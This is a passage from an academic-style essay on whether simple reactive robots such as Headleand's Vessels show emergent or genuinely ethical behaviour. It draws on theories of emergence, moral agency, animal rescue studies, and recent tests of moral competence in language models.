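Finally, the experimenter should tell some viewers how the machines work before they watch, for example that an Altruism Vessel moves off because red light speeds up its motors. If these viewers used far fewer moral words than the others, the Vessel's moral appearance would depend largely on viewers not knowing the wiring. If they still called it self-sacrificing, the experimenter should ask what they meant. Some might mean only that it leaves the lamp and often dies, which is true, while others might think it is trying to help.

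## Whether the behaviour is emergent

Observers cannot tell by watching the Vessels whether a pattern of behaviour came from many parts interacting or from one line of the design. Headleand calls the Vessels' behaviour emergent, and explains emergence as qualities of behaviour "that you may not expect or predict". This definition is too broad because it also covers a coin toss and a robot with a loose wire, which are unpredictable but don't involve parts working together to produce something new.

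### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) gives a stricter definition. It applies to systems made of small parts that change step by step according to rules. A pattern in the whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules and the starting conditions but can be derived only by simulation, which means working through the steps in order.

One of his examples is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. A square of four living cells never changes. Anyone can work this out from the rules, so the square's stability isn't weakly emergent. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly, sends out small patterns that travel across the grid, and settles down after 1,103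 steps. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would stop growing was to run it.

Weak emergence does not depend on how much anyone knows. Bedau points out that even a vastly more powerful calculator would have to go through the same steps, only faster.

In strong emergence, the whole system has a power of its own that acts on the parts directly rather than through their interactions. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic". He also notes that its defenders kept citing the same scientific papers, most about 25 years old, which suggests that scientists made little use of the idea.

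The builders of simple ethical machines need only weak emergence. At each step, Headleand's program calculates each Vessel's movement from that Vessel's own sensors and wiring. A crowd affects a Vessel only through individual neighbours that bump into it, block it or shine on its sensor. Headleand would have had to program any further influence from the crowd, and that influence would then not be emergent.

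The need for simulation may not be enough to make a pattern emergent. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the pattern must also be compressible, meaning that a much shorter description can capture it. The exact positions of all 15 Vessels at step 7,000 probably cannot be derived without simulation either, but we wouldn't call that list of numbers a behaviour. In contrast, "the inner Vessels leave and the outsiders take their places" describes thousands of steps in a few words.

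It is hard to prove that no shortcut exists, but there is a general proof for the Game of Life. People can build a working computer out of its patterns, and no single method can tell whether any given computer program will ever stop, so no method can tell whether any given starting pattern will ever settle down. Nobody has proved anything similar about the Vessels. A critic could find a formula that predicts the average number of survivors from, for example, the size of the charging zone and the speed of charging. Until someone does, running the simulation 200 times and averaging the results is a reasonable method. Bedau thinks observing many runs is generally the only way to discover laws about weakly emergent patterns.

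### Design, observation and surprise

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère propose a more practical test with three conditions, inspired by Turing's test for intelligence.

- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
- Observation: an observer who fully understands the design describes the overall behaviour in a different language.
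- Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Under the test, the observer has to know the design. Someone who finds a Vessel courteous without having seen its wiring may be surprised to learn how it works, but that surprise is not evidence of emergence.

A simulated ant devised by Christopher Langton passes the test for emergence. When the ant lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right, and when it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. The rules are stated in a design language of single moves, but the highway is described in a separate observation language, and knowing the rules does not make the highway easier to foresee.

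Wall-following in robots is not emergent if an emergent behaviour must be hard to predict from its parts. Anyone who knows that a robot has one behaviour that seeks walls and another that avoids obstacles can easily see that it will travel alongside a wall. The roboticist Luc Steels had called wall-following emergent because the robot never senses whether it is keeping an equal distance from the wall. By his definition, a behaviour is emergent if describing it requires categories that are not needed to describe the parts. Almost everything the Vessels do would qualify, since their circuits contain nothing about courtesy, sharing or social class.

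The obvious weakness of the test is that surprise depends on the observer. Ronald and colleagues say that simulated flocks of birds clearly passed in 1987 but might not pass now, because the technique has become familiar in computer graphics. The birds still follow the same three steering rules, so if flocking was weakly emergent in 1987, it still is.

Ronald and colleagues try to limit this problem by considering how quickly the surprise fades once the observer thinks about the design. They also suggest that experimenters could record their expectations beforehand. This seems the better safeguard, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw a result coming. For each class of Vessel, Headleand's thesis describes the circuit and what it should do before reporting what happened in the simulation. This is only a rough substitute for recording expectations beforehand, since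 Headleand may have written the description after seeing the results.

### How much the designers put in

The table below orders the behaviours by how close they are to what the designers specified, starting with the closest.

| Behaviour | What the designers specified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| An Altruism Vessel leaves a lamp when a neighbour is in distress | nearby red light speeds up the motors | almost nothing |
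| Altruism Vessels die between lamps | the same response | how long each Vessel has to charge |
| Value Vessels take turns | when a Vessel responds to others and when it ignores them | how the departures and returns fit together |
| Evolved robots share food | the act of sharing, the points and how related the robots are | how often they share and how they find food |
| Utilitarianism Vessels rotate | the response to average welfare nearby | any exchange of places |
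| Hedonism Vessels form an inner circle and outsiders | responses to lamps and bumps | any division into groups |

The Altruism Vessel's departure from the lamp is not emergent by either test. Headleand states when describing the circuit that a Vessel wired this way would always move to let others get closer. The resulting deaths are less obvious but still easy to predict, since a machine that leaves whenever a needy neighbour arrives will have trouble staying charged. Only the number of deaths seems to require simulation.

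Headleand added the relay to the Value Vessel to stop these deaths, so "charges, leaves and comes back" nearly describes the circuit. But the circuit doesn't schedule the Vessels' visits to the lamp. All 15 Vessels had the same wiring, so they might have left and returned together, leaving the lamp alternately deserted and crowded. Instead, their movements were staggered well enough to keep almost all of them alive. This staggering is a better candidate for emergence than any one Vessel's turn-taking.

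The rotation of the Utilitarianism Vessels is the strongest case of emergence among the Vessels. In describing the circuit, Headleand predicts that one Vessel may appear to make way for another, but the continuing cycle appears only in the account of the simulation. It is hard to tell from the circuit whether the inner Vessels will leave one by one, all at once or not at all, because each departure changes the average welfare that the others detect. The pattern is also easy to describe briefly, so it would meet Berenstain's extra condition.

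The hedonists' outsiders are a harder case. The wiring contains nothing about groups, but the Vessels' responses to light and bumps are enough to explain the outsiders. This is much like combining wall-seeking with obstacle avoidance. An observer who thought carefully about the two responses might have predicted that Vessels would stay still at the centre and keep moving at the edge. A pattern can therefore be easy to derive even when it is very different from anything the designer wrote.

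### Emergence in evolved robots

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, find that evolved robots pass the test because even their designers usually cannot fully explain how the robots' controls produce their behaviour. They add that designers usually state what they are selecting for in the language of observation, such as collecting food or avoiding obstacles. The goal therefore does not surprise the designers, although the way the robot achieves it may.

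In the food-sharing robots, the behaviour that looks most moral, sharing, was the least emergent. The designers built in the act of sharing, and Hamilton's rule predicted whether it would spread before anyone ran the experiment. Behaviour that can be predicted by such a shortcut is not weakly emergent. By contrast, no formula predicted how the robots' networks would find food and push it to the wall.

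Bedau describes a simulation by Norman Packard in which selection produced a result that was harder to derive. The simulated agents had genes that determined how they reacted to their surroundings, and in one version each agent also had a gene for its own mutation rate. Mutation rates typically fell to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 when selection acted on that gene, but wandered when the gene could only drift at random. In one run, the experimenters scrambled all the genes for behaviour at step 333,333. Mutation rates rose sharply while the population relearned how to find food, then fell back.

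The experimenters had expected mutation rates to settle in this range because populations with fixed rates had done best near it. But they knew this only from earlier simulations, whereas Hamilton's rule comes from algebra.

Emergence may not be an advantage in a machine that affects people. Headleand expects critics to call emergent ethical systems unsafe because nobody can foresee everything they will do, and replies that this objection works only if ethical agents must be infallible, which people are not. This reply misses part of the worry, because a designer who accepts that a machine will make mistakes can still want to know how bad they could be.

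Ronald and Sipper compare a mail cart that follows painted lines with an imagined cleaning robot that evolved to pick up 72 per cent of the rubbish on an office floor. Engineers understand the cart well enough to know where it will go. They can trust the robot only after rigorous testing, because they have no theory of when it will fail.

### From insects to people

Even if simple machines show some emergent behaviour, more elaborate ones may not come to behave like people. Rodney Brooks, who proposed the subsumption architecture, argued that builders could get from insect-like robots to human-like intelligence by adding layers. Jordanous (2020) describes the plan in Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* as using the evolution of human intelligence to guide the design of artificial intelligence. Brooks noted that evolution took about 3 billion years to get from single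 cells to insects, but only another 450 million to reach people. He concluded that moving around and reacting to the world must be the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do both.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, replied to Brooks in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He accepted that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but denied that this is true of nearly everything people do. He attributed five assumptions to Brooks and objected to them roughly as follows.

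1. *Behaviour consists of separate skills, each with its own sensing and control.* Skills built this way are hard to transfer. A robot hand that finds drinks cans by looking for a streak of red will not know what to do with a coffee cup.
2. *Builders can perfect simple skills and add harder ones on top.* Simple skills can carry out parts of a task without being able to organise it. Someone making tea can pour and stir without much thought, but has to work out how many cups the guests will need.
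3. *The world provides enough information to guide almost any skill, so a creature needs no internal model.* This works for a jigsaw puzzle, because a piece that fits now will not cause trouble later. It fails when the right action depends on the distant future or on what someone else will do.
4. *A creature has to detect only a few features of its surroundings.* To retrace its steps, it may have to recognise from behind an object it has seen only from the front, which requires a fuller description of the object's shape.
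5. *The surroundings and a fixed order of priorities can determine which skill takes over.* Kirsh calls this the "refrigerator model of desire": the creature opens the door, and its strongest want selects something. This becomes unworkable when it has many desires to weigh, such as taste, diet and the prospect of a better meal later.

Kirsh proposes instead that people also use concepts. A creature with a concept can recognise a property that several things share and consider whether something else might have it too. His example is a child who does not hit a dog because the child knows it would hurt the dog, even though the child cannot see the dog's capacity to feel pain.

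This example shows a major simplification in Headleand's experiment. Each Vessel displays its welfare as a coloured light, so a neighbour can respond to its need without inferring anything. The third assumption is therefore true by design. The Value Vessel also relies on the fifth, since a single threshold settles the conflict between its own needs and those of others.

Kirsh also attributes the speed of human evolution to language, which let people store knowledge and pass it on much faster than genes change. If he is right, human reasoning may have appeared quickly because language was a powerful new ability, not because reasoning is a small step from what insects do. Brooks's timeline cannot settle the question, because the time something took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to build.

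Some of Kirsh's objections are weaker now than when he made them. He often argues that it is hard to see how a machine could do something without concepts or explicit descriptions, but trained neural networks can now recognise objects from unfamiliar angles without anyone programming a description of each one. This only partly supports Brooks, because these networks learn internal representations from large amounts of data rather than being built up from hand-designed reflexes.

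Müller (2007) argues in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* that Brooks's systems contain about as much representation as traditional ones, and that the real difference is their lack of central control. Müller considers that approach promising for intelligent agents, but not for conscious ones, and therefore not for human-like AI.

Kirsh leaves open whether adding layers could lead to human-like intelligence, because one of the layers could supply concepts. But that layer would be a new kind of part, and the success of the lower layers would be little evidence that anyone could build it.

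### What became of the programme

In the 1990s, Brooks's group applied its approach to Cog, a robot with a human-like head, torso and arms. Cog could reach for objects it saw and turn a crank. The group stopped developing it in about 2003, when it was still far from human intelligence. Brooks had more success with simpler machines. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

Headleand mentions the humanoid robot Cog when discussing the criticism that an architecture modelled on insects may not apply to people. But using that kind of architecture in a robot with a human shape does not show that the architecture can produce human abilities.

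Builders have not got far with Braitenberg's later types either, partly because his descriptions become too vague to follow. Some have added learning and evolution by their own methods. Dvoretskii, Gong and colleagues describe three approaches in *Braitenberg Vehicles as Developmental Neurosimulation* (2020). One uses a genetic algorithm to evolve the network between sensors and motors. Another strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, much as Braitenberg's imaginary wire "mnemotrix" does. The third looks for group behaviour among agents with fixed wiring. They write that complex behaviour requires "a more complete representation" than a standard Braitenberg vehicle has, which supports Kirsh's view more than Brooks's.

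Headleand conjectures that breeding Vessels over many generations could be "one possible route" to reactive agents that make ethical decisions. But Headleand also writes in the thesis that the Vessels may be no more than "ethical insects", with a significant conceptual gap between them and human-like ethical behaviour, and leaves open whether the approach can scale. Headleand moved to the Trilogy architecture and designed much of the helping behaviour directly, instead of adding more wires to close the gap.

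### More parts, more variety and more morality

Headleand writes that each new class of Vessel builds on the last, "producing increasingly complex emergent behaviours". But adding parts does not reliably make behaviour more varied, and more varied behaviour does not reliably bring a machine closer to morality.

Behaviour can change completely without any new parts. Crossing the two wires of Vehicle 3a, for example, makes it start turning away from the light. Behaviour can also change because a machine takes in less information, as it did when Headleand turned the Utilitarianism Vessel into the Altruism Vessel.

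More varied behaviour need not be more moral either. The R pentomino produces hugely varied patterns, none of which is good or bad. Headleand thought that rewiring Vessels at random might produce vengeance, and robots have evolved to hide food from one another as well as to share it. Considerate behaviour can be monotonous, and a machine that stops every time someone is in its way may be preferable to one with a hundred responses.

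Cardoso and Pereira claim, more ambitiously, that moral autonomy itself can emerge in machines by degrees. They reject the traditional view that a being either has autonomy or lacks it, pointing to children and intelligent animals as cases in between. They suggest assessing machines by how far they control themselves, adapt to their environment and respond to it, and place their own programs near the bottom of this scale.

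Autonomy may well come in degrees, but this does not make it emergent in Bedau's sense, since a designer can also add abilities one at a time. The spread of cooperation in the simulations may be emergent, but the ability to recognise intentions, which helped cooperation spread, was part of the design.

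## Whether such mechanisms amount to ethical reasoning

The rotation of Vessels around a lamp may be emergent, but it could emerge without any Vessel moving for a moral reason. The rotation therefore does not show that the Vessels' mechanism is ethical reasoning.

1. Ethical reasoning requires responding to considerations as reasons.
2. A reactive agent responds only to a signal.
3. Therefore, a reactive agent does not reason ethically.

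A consideration is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as that a neighbour is starving. An agent responds to it as a reason when it acts because of that fact, and so would act differently if it learned that the neighbour had just eaten. Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* uses a standard account, going back to David Hume, in which a reason combines a belief with a "pro-attitude" such as a desire. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes she will find it there. A moral reason to give to charity might combine the judgement that it is good to maximise pleasure with the belief that a donation would do so.

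The first premise doesn't require deliberation. A woman who grabs a child at the edge of a road acts for a reason even if she has no time to think. The second premise needs more care because every agent gets its information through signals. A nurse learns from a groan or a facial expression that a patient is in pain. But the nurse uses the groan to find out about the patient, and would stop worrying if it turned out to be from the television. The argument depends on whether a Vessel can do anything similar.

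### A red lamp on the wall

Suppose an experimenter builds a wall near the lamp where Altruism Vessels charge and fixes a red light to the wall, as red as a Vessel with a welfare of −0.6. If an Altruism Vessel has no other distressed neighbour in range, its empathy sensor reads −0.6 whether the light comes from a starving Vessel or from the wall, and the Vessel drives off in both cases.

The wall lamp would do more damage than a real starving Vessel because it always stays red. A starving Vessel turns bluer when it reaches the charging lamp and stops driving the others away. Contented neighbours cannot offset the wall lamp's effect, because an Altruism Vessel does not respond to them. If the wall lamp were close to the only charging lamp, it would probably kill most of the Vessels.

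Two other classes would do better, though neither would detect that the light was false. A Utilitarianism Vessel with a welfare of 0.8, one unit from the wall lamp, would get a reading of (0.8 − 0.48) / 1.8, or about +0.18, and stay. A Value Vessel would leave, but its relay would disconnect the sensor once its own welfare fell below 0.

People also respond to false signals. Someone might run into a house because of a scream from a film, but once she sees the television, she knows she no longer has a reason to help. An Altruism Vessel could drive right up to the wall lamp and still respond as before. It would also ignore a starving Vessel whose bulb had failed.

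A builder could add a sensor that ignores stationary lights, but then a red lamp on a toy train would fool the Vessel. With enough of these additions, the second premise might stop being true. If a machine combined many kinds of evidence into one estimate of whether another Vessel needed charge, and used that estimate to choose among different actions, the estimate would function partly as a belief. The wall lamp objection therefore applies to the Vessels' wiring but not to machines in general.

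In an Altruism Vessel, one signal serves as both belief and desire, since a negative reading directly speeds up the motors. The shell-game robots kept the two separate, since the same predictions could be used to help or harm the player. Misselhorn uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for states that function like beliefs and desires but without consciousness. The shell-game robots are better candidates for having such states than any Vessel.

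### Mousetraps and merchants

A critic can object that an Altruism Vessel differs from a mousetrap only in what sets it off and what it does next. A mousetrap reliably snaps when something presses its plate. The result matters a great deal to the mouse, but nobody thinks the trap is cruel, and a trap that catches mice alive isn't merciful either.

A machine is no closer to having a motive just because the strength of its response varies. A trap that snapped harder for heavier animals would still have no motive. The same applies to a Vessel, though a defender might reply that its response varies with both the strength of the light and the number of neighbours.

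Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, describes a more serious example from the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson. The people who built and laid a landmine are responsible when someone steps on it and it explodes, even if they are far away. Johnson thinks they would still be responsible if the mine assessed its surroundings before exploding, because people would have developed its rules. She treats the artefact, its designer and its user as one moral entity that can be evaluated together. On this view, any concern for others in an Altruism Vessel's behaviour belongs to Headleand.

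Immanuel Kant distinguished between acting from duty and acting in accordance with it. A merchant who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business acts only in accordance with duty. The Altruism Vessel falls short even of the merchant because it has no reason for what it does, whereas he has a reason for his prices and would change them if fairness became unprofitable.

Kant's standard is demanding, and many philosophers think that helping out of sympathy has moral worth even if the helper never thinks about duty. Failing Kant's standard would therefore not by itself show that a Vessel has no moral motive. The wall lamp is better evidence that it has none, because sympathy also requires someone to sympathize with.

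### "Mindless morality"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent does not need a mind, a view they called "mindless morality". In their view, an agent must be able to interact with its surroundings, change its state without an outside cause, and change the rules it operates by. It counts as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They separated moral agency from responsibility, so a machine could be the source of a wrong without deserving blame.

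A Vessel interacts with its surroundings, and its battery runs down without anything acting on it. But its wiring is fixed, so it does not seem to meet the third condition, that it can change its own rules. For Floridi and Sanders, the answer depends on how much detail an observer uses to describe the system. An observer who could not see the Value Vessel's relay might think that it had changed its own rules, while one with the circuit diagram would see one fixed rule.

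This account helps trace harm through complicated software, where there may be no single person to blame. But it redefines moral agency without showing that a machine reasons, since a Vessel that met all three conditions could still mistake the wall lamp for a neighbour.

The philosopher James Moor's classification is more informative because it distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent.

| Kind | What it takes | Example |
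|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | its effects are good or bad for people | a watch that reminds its owner of appointments |
| Implicit ethical agent | its construction reflects moral values | a cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | it represents ethical information and decides on that basis | none that clearly qualifies |
| Full ethical agent | it also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | a human adult |

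The simulated Vessels are not even ethical impact agents if nobody is affected when one of them "dies". If someone built them as real robots that shared a charger with electric wheelchairs, they would affect people. The Value Vessel would then be an implicit ethical agent, because Headleand designed it to let others charge. It would not be an explicit one, because it represents its neighbours' welfare as a single number and does not represent why that number matters.

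The e-puck that rescues robots from a hole is harder to classify. Sharkey considers calling it an explicit ethical agent because it compares outcomes for itself and others, but thinks "implicit" may be better because the robot handles only one kind of situation and cannot justify its decisions. Moor wrote in 2007 that explicit ethical agents were still "futuristic".

### Reactions first, reasons later

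An agent rarely has enough time to work out all the consequences of an action. Allen, in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that dispositions to react in acceptable ways are an essential part of moral agency. This is a good reply to the view that a quick response cannot be moral.

But Allen also says that people can review their reactions afterwards. Pride, regret or shame may strengthen or weaken a disposition, and so may a decision to live up to a principle. An Altruism Vessel has the quick reaction but cannot review it, so the surviving Vessels respond to red light in the same way no matter how many others die without saving anyone.

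The psychologist Jonathan Haidt goes further and argues that much moral reasoning comes after the judgement and serves to justify it. Haidt and colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, with no harm to either. Many people said this was wrong because of the risk to a child. When reminded that the story ruled this out, they often kept their judgement but could no longer explain it. Headleand cites Haidt's view to support the reactive approach.

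If Haidt is right, people reason less than most moral philosophers suppose, and so are more like Vessels. This is no reason to think that Vessels reason more than they seem to. Haidt also allows that people can change one another's intuitions by giving reasons, whereas giving a Vessel reasons cannot change how it responds to a lamp.

Experience may also build reasons into intuitions. Lacewing's *Expert moral intuition and its development* contrasts Haidt's emphasis on innate factors with the psychologist Darcia Narvaez's account of how people develop moral expertise. An experienced nurse may respond to distress immediately because they have learned over many years which responses help. Headleand gave the Vessels their response in one step, so they have no such history.

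### Morality by degrees

As Sharkey describes it, the philosopher Peter Asaro proposes a continuum of moral agency, with no sharp line between moral agents and everything else. A robot near the bottom might choose at random among moral options. Others could follow programmed principles, learn principles, or evolve their own ethical systems. Asaro thinks a fully autonomous moral agent would also need abilities such as consciousness and reflection on its own judgements.

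Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rate machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while the reverse may be true of a program that teaches medical ethics. A Vessel steers itself, so it has some autonomy, and the Altruism Vessel has a very narrow sensitivity to others' welfare. But its designer decided in advance how it should respond. Wallach and Allen call this "operational morality" and reserve "functional morality" for machines that can assess moral challenges themselves.

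A gradualist can also challenge the second premise. Each neuron in a human brain responds only to signals, so if responding to signals ruled out reasoning, people could not reason either. This shows that a system made entirely of reactive parts may respond to reasons, but not that every such system does. A brain can correct a signal from the eyes, ears or memory by using the others, but an Altruism Vessel's empathy sensor is not connected to anything that could correct it.

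The philosopher Patricia Churchland offers a biological version of gradualism, arguing that mammals extend the care they take of themselves to their young and then to others, and that feelings of attachment and distress underlie this. If so, morality grew from simpler capacities. But the Vessels may lack the right ones, because an Altruism Vessel does not even respond to its own welfare.

### Ants, rats and moral subjects

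Animals are a useful test because many of them help one another and few people think they reason about ethics. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals are moral subjects, meaning that moral reasons sometimes motivate them. An animal might help another out of compassion, for example, but it would not be a moral agent in Rowlands's sense, because it cannot examine its motives and is not responsible for them.

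If Rowlands is right, an animal can act for a moral reason without being able to say what the reason is. This seriously challenges any version of the main argument that requires reflection. But the animal's motive still has to concern another's suffering, so Rowlands's account doesn't automatically include the Vessels.

Experiments on rescue show how hard it is to establish a motive. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied ants down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Ants from the same nest dug away the sand, pulled at the trapped ants' legs and bit the thread. They did not do this for ants from another colony or for unconscious nestmates. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats learned to open a tube that held a trapped cagemate. When a second tube contained chocolate, the rats opened both and often left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

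Bartal's team interpreted the rats' rescues as evidence of empathy, while the ant researchers explained their results without it. In "Pro-sociality without empathy" (2012), Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the ants, argued that the rat results did not justify this difference in interpretation. They argued that evidence of empathy would have to show that the rescuer represents the other's emotional state and has the goal of improving it. They proposed testing whether rescuers stop when the outcome loses its value, and whether they are sensitive to what their actions cause.

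Other researchers suggested that the rats wanted company. A later experiment by Bartal's group found that rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing cagemates but still opened a tube for chocolate. This suggests that the rescuers' own distress mattered. A distressed rat might want the other rat to be safe, or it might only want the upsetting sounds and smells to stop.

The same ambiguity affects the Altruism Vessel. When it drives away from a starving neighbour, it makes room at the lamp but also gets out of range of the red light, so an observer could just as well say that it was fleeing from misery. An experimenter can test whether a rat only wants to escape the sounds, since such a rat might be content to move out of earshot. No such test is needed for the Altruism Vessel, because its wiring shows that it has neither goal. Its motors slow down once it is more than 5 units away.

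### Sharkey's and Véliz's objections

Sharkey thinks engineers use the word "ethical" too freely. She argues that stopping a robot from entering a hole is a matter of safety, and that moral competence applies to situations with some ambiguity and no single correct answer. This seems too narrow, because clear cases can be moral too. In Allen's example, utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab a stranger on a train.

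Sharkey also objects that programmers determine what these robots do. Misselhorn replies that programmers cannot anticipate every decision of a complex system such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. This reply works better for learning machines than for the Altruism Vessel, whose departures Headleand could predict from the circuit.

Sharkey's worry about language is harder to dismiss. If people call a machine humane, they may assume it has other human qualities and forget who is responsible for what it does. Allen thinks the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" might instead make users wary. That may be optimistic, since Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people may respond to a program as if it had a human-like mind even when they know it is a program.

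Sharkey endorses a test by Keith Miller and colleagues, who hold that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can sense its surroundings, rate how acceptable a situation is, and reprogram itself to do better in future. The e-puck fails because it keeps no record of its decisions. The test is checkable, but it may be too easy to pass. The food-sharing agents in Yoshida and Man's experiments sensed a partner's energy, received a score and changed their behaviour to improve it, but a thief could do the same if the score were the amount stolen.

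The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in "Moral zombies" (2021) that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient. A moral zombie would behave like a moral agent without experiencing anything. Véliz thinks that an agent that has never felt pain or pleasure cannot properly understand what it means to hurt someone, and so cannot be morally autonomous or accountable.

Misselhorn replies that moral agency comes in degrees, so a machine without consciousness may still be a functional moral agent, though not a responsible one. On both views, such a machine doesn't deserve blame, but the views differ on whether something that can process moral considerations without feeling anything should count as a moral agent.

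The Vessels do not help settle whether moral agency requires feeling, because feeling would not be enough to make them respond to reasons. An Altruism Vessel that felt pain whenever red light reached its sensor would be sentient, but it would still leave the charging lamp because of a red light on a wall.

### Seven competencies for a moral robot

In *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) also want morality to develop from a robot's own sensors and movements, but they think this takes much more than a Vessel has. They imagine a robot that sees one agent hit another. The robot would need seven competencies to respond morally.

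| Competency | What it would contribute | Altruism Vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Values grounded in its body | some things are good or bad for the robot itself | has a battery, but its own welfare does not affect its motors |
| Development | its values form through dealings with others | none |
| Social emotions | it reacts to others' expressions and expects praise or blame | reacts to others' lights |
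| Learning by observation | it learns from the victim's cry that hitting hurts | none |
| Causation and responsibility | it recognises who caused the harm | none |
| Anticipating consequences | it predicts what would happen if it stepped in | none |
| Inferring others' goals | it works out whether stepping in would help or hinder | none |

Several of these abilities would help with the wall lamp. A robot that understood causes could learn that none of its actions made the lamp less red, and one that inferred goals would find that the lamp had no goal.

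Balkenius and colleagues define emotions in a way that engineers can program. Shame is the expectation of social punishment, and pride is the expectation of social reward. They calculate how good or bad the robot's state is after an event by subtracting the value it expected from the value of what happened. If the robot expects praise worth 0.6 and gets none, the result is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, a form of frustration.

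They argue that the seven competencies would lay the foundation for robots that feel guilt and compassion. This claim goes beyond their definitions. A robot that avoids hitting people because it expects scorn is like Kant's merchant, who treats customers fairly only because it is good for business. The robot might hit people if nobody was watching. Compassion would require the victim's pain to matter to the robot even then. Its ability to learn from the victim's distress might provide this, but shame as they define it would not.

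### Performance and competence in language models

Language models raise the opposite problem from the Vessels, because they can discuss moral reasons at length. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). They describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without carrying it out.

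The philosopher Joshua May explained the tests he and his co-authors propose to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. Researchers should use cases that the models have not seen, since the training text includes familiar dilemmas and their answers. They should also reword the cases, change their format, and vary both the details that matter morally and those that don't. For example, it may be acceptable to lie to your spouse to keep a surprise party secret, but not because it is Tuesday. May does not think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might.

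Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in this way. In one of their three dilemmas, an AI agent detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer wants it to act at once. Libert and colleagues wrote each dilemma in five wordings, at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times. They looked for four properties.

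- Stability: rewording does not change the decision.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, decisions move in one direction or stay the same.
- Decisiveness: the model does not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability: the model does not choose an option that is worse for everyone.

No model had all four properties in all three dilemmas. Rewording alone shifted a model's rate of choosing an action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the shift exceeded 50 points in at least one dilemma. These figures may not apply to the stronger models released since.

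An Altruism Vessel would do very well on the first three properties, as would a mousetrap. The same reading always produces the same movement, more red light never slows the Vessel down, and its behavior is never random. The Vessel would fail on the fourth because it leaves the lamp even when it is blocking nobody, which harms it and helps no one. Libert and colleagues present the four properties only as a minimum, and acknowledge that a firm preference may be the easiest way to score well on the first three.

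In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) look at the reasoning itself. They criticise tests that point out the morally relevant features in advance, and assess whether a model can identify those features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgement, and recognise when it needs more information.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that when leading models wrote their own marking guides for moral analyses, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in guides written by people. This is good evidence that the models can identify morally relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that those considerations determine their decisions, since a model could list them all and still decide differently when the wording changes. The Vessels respond to too little of a situation, while the models in Libert and colleagues'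 study also responded to things that should not have mattered.

### Telling a response from a reason

An experimenter could use five kinds of test to find out whether an agent responds to reasons. They would work best together, because a designer could build a machine to pass any single test.

The wall lamp is the simplest example of a false signal. For language models, the equivalent is a detail that should not matter morally. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very small changes to the labels in driverless-car dilemmas could change which moral preferences a model appeared to have. Being fooled once proves little, so the experimenter should also give the agent a way to discover that the signal is false.

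The experimenter could test the agent in a new situation by presenting a familiar need in an unfamiliar form, such as a starving Vessel that has a broken bulb and keeps bumping into others. An agent that cared about the need would look for other signs of it. The builder must not have prepared the agent for that case, or the test would only measure the builder's foresight.

In a conflict test, the experimenter would keep the signal the same while changing what an agent gives up by acting and whether the action helps. For example, a starving Vessel might already have a free space beside it, so that nobody needed to move. An Altruism Vessel would leave anyway, as would a Value Vessel with positive welfare, but an agent responding to the starving Vessel's need for a space would stay.

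Suppose a builder gave the empathy sensor simple habituation, so that its response faded if a light stayed red for a long time. The Vessel would eventually ignore the wall lamp and might seem to have recognised its mistake, but it would also ignore a neighbour that had been starving for just as long. An agent that had recognised its error would ignore the lamp and still help the neighbour.

An experimenter could test whether an agent can revise a rule. After several Vessels have left a lamp to make room for one newcomer, an agent might work out that only one of them needed to move. It should then apply this elsewhere, for example by staying where it is at a blocked doorway when another agent has already stepped aside. The experimenter would also have to check why the agent changed its rule. If it began staying put only because leaving drained its battery, it would have learned about its own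 interests. If it stayed when leaving was useless but still left when a neighbour needed its space, even though this drained its battery, the neighbour's need would better explain the change.
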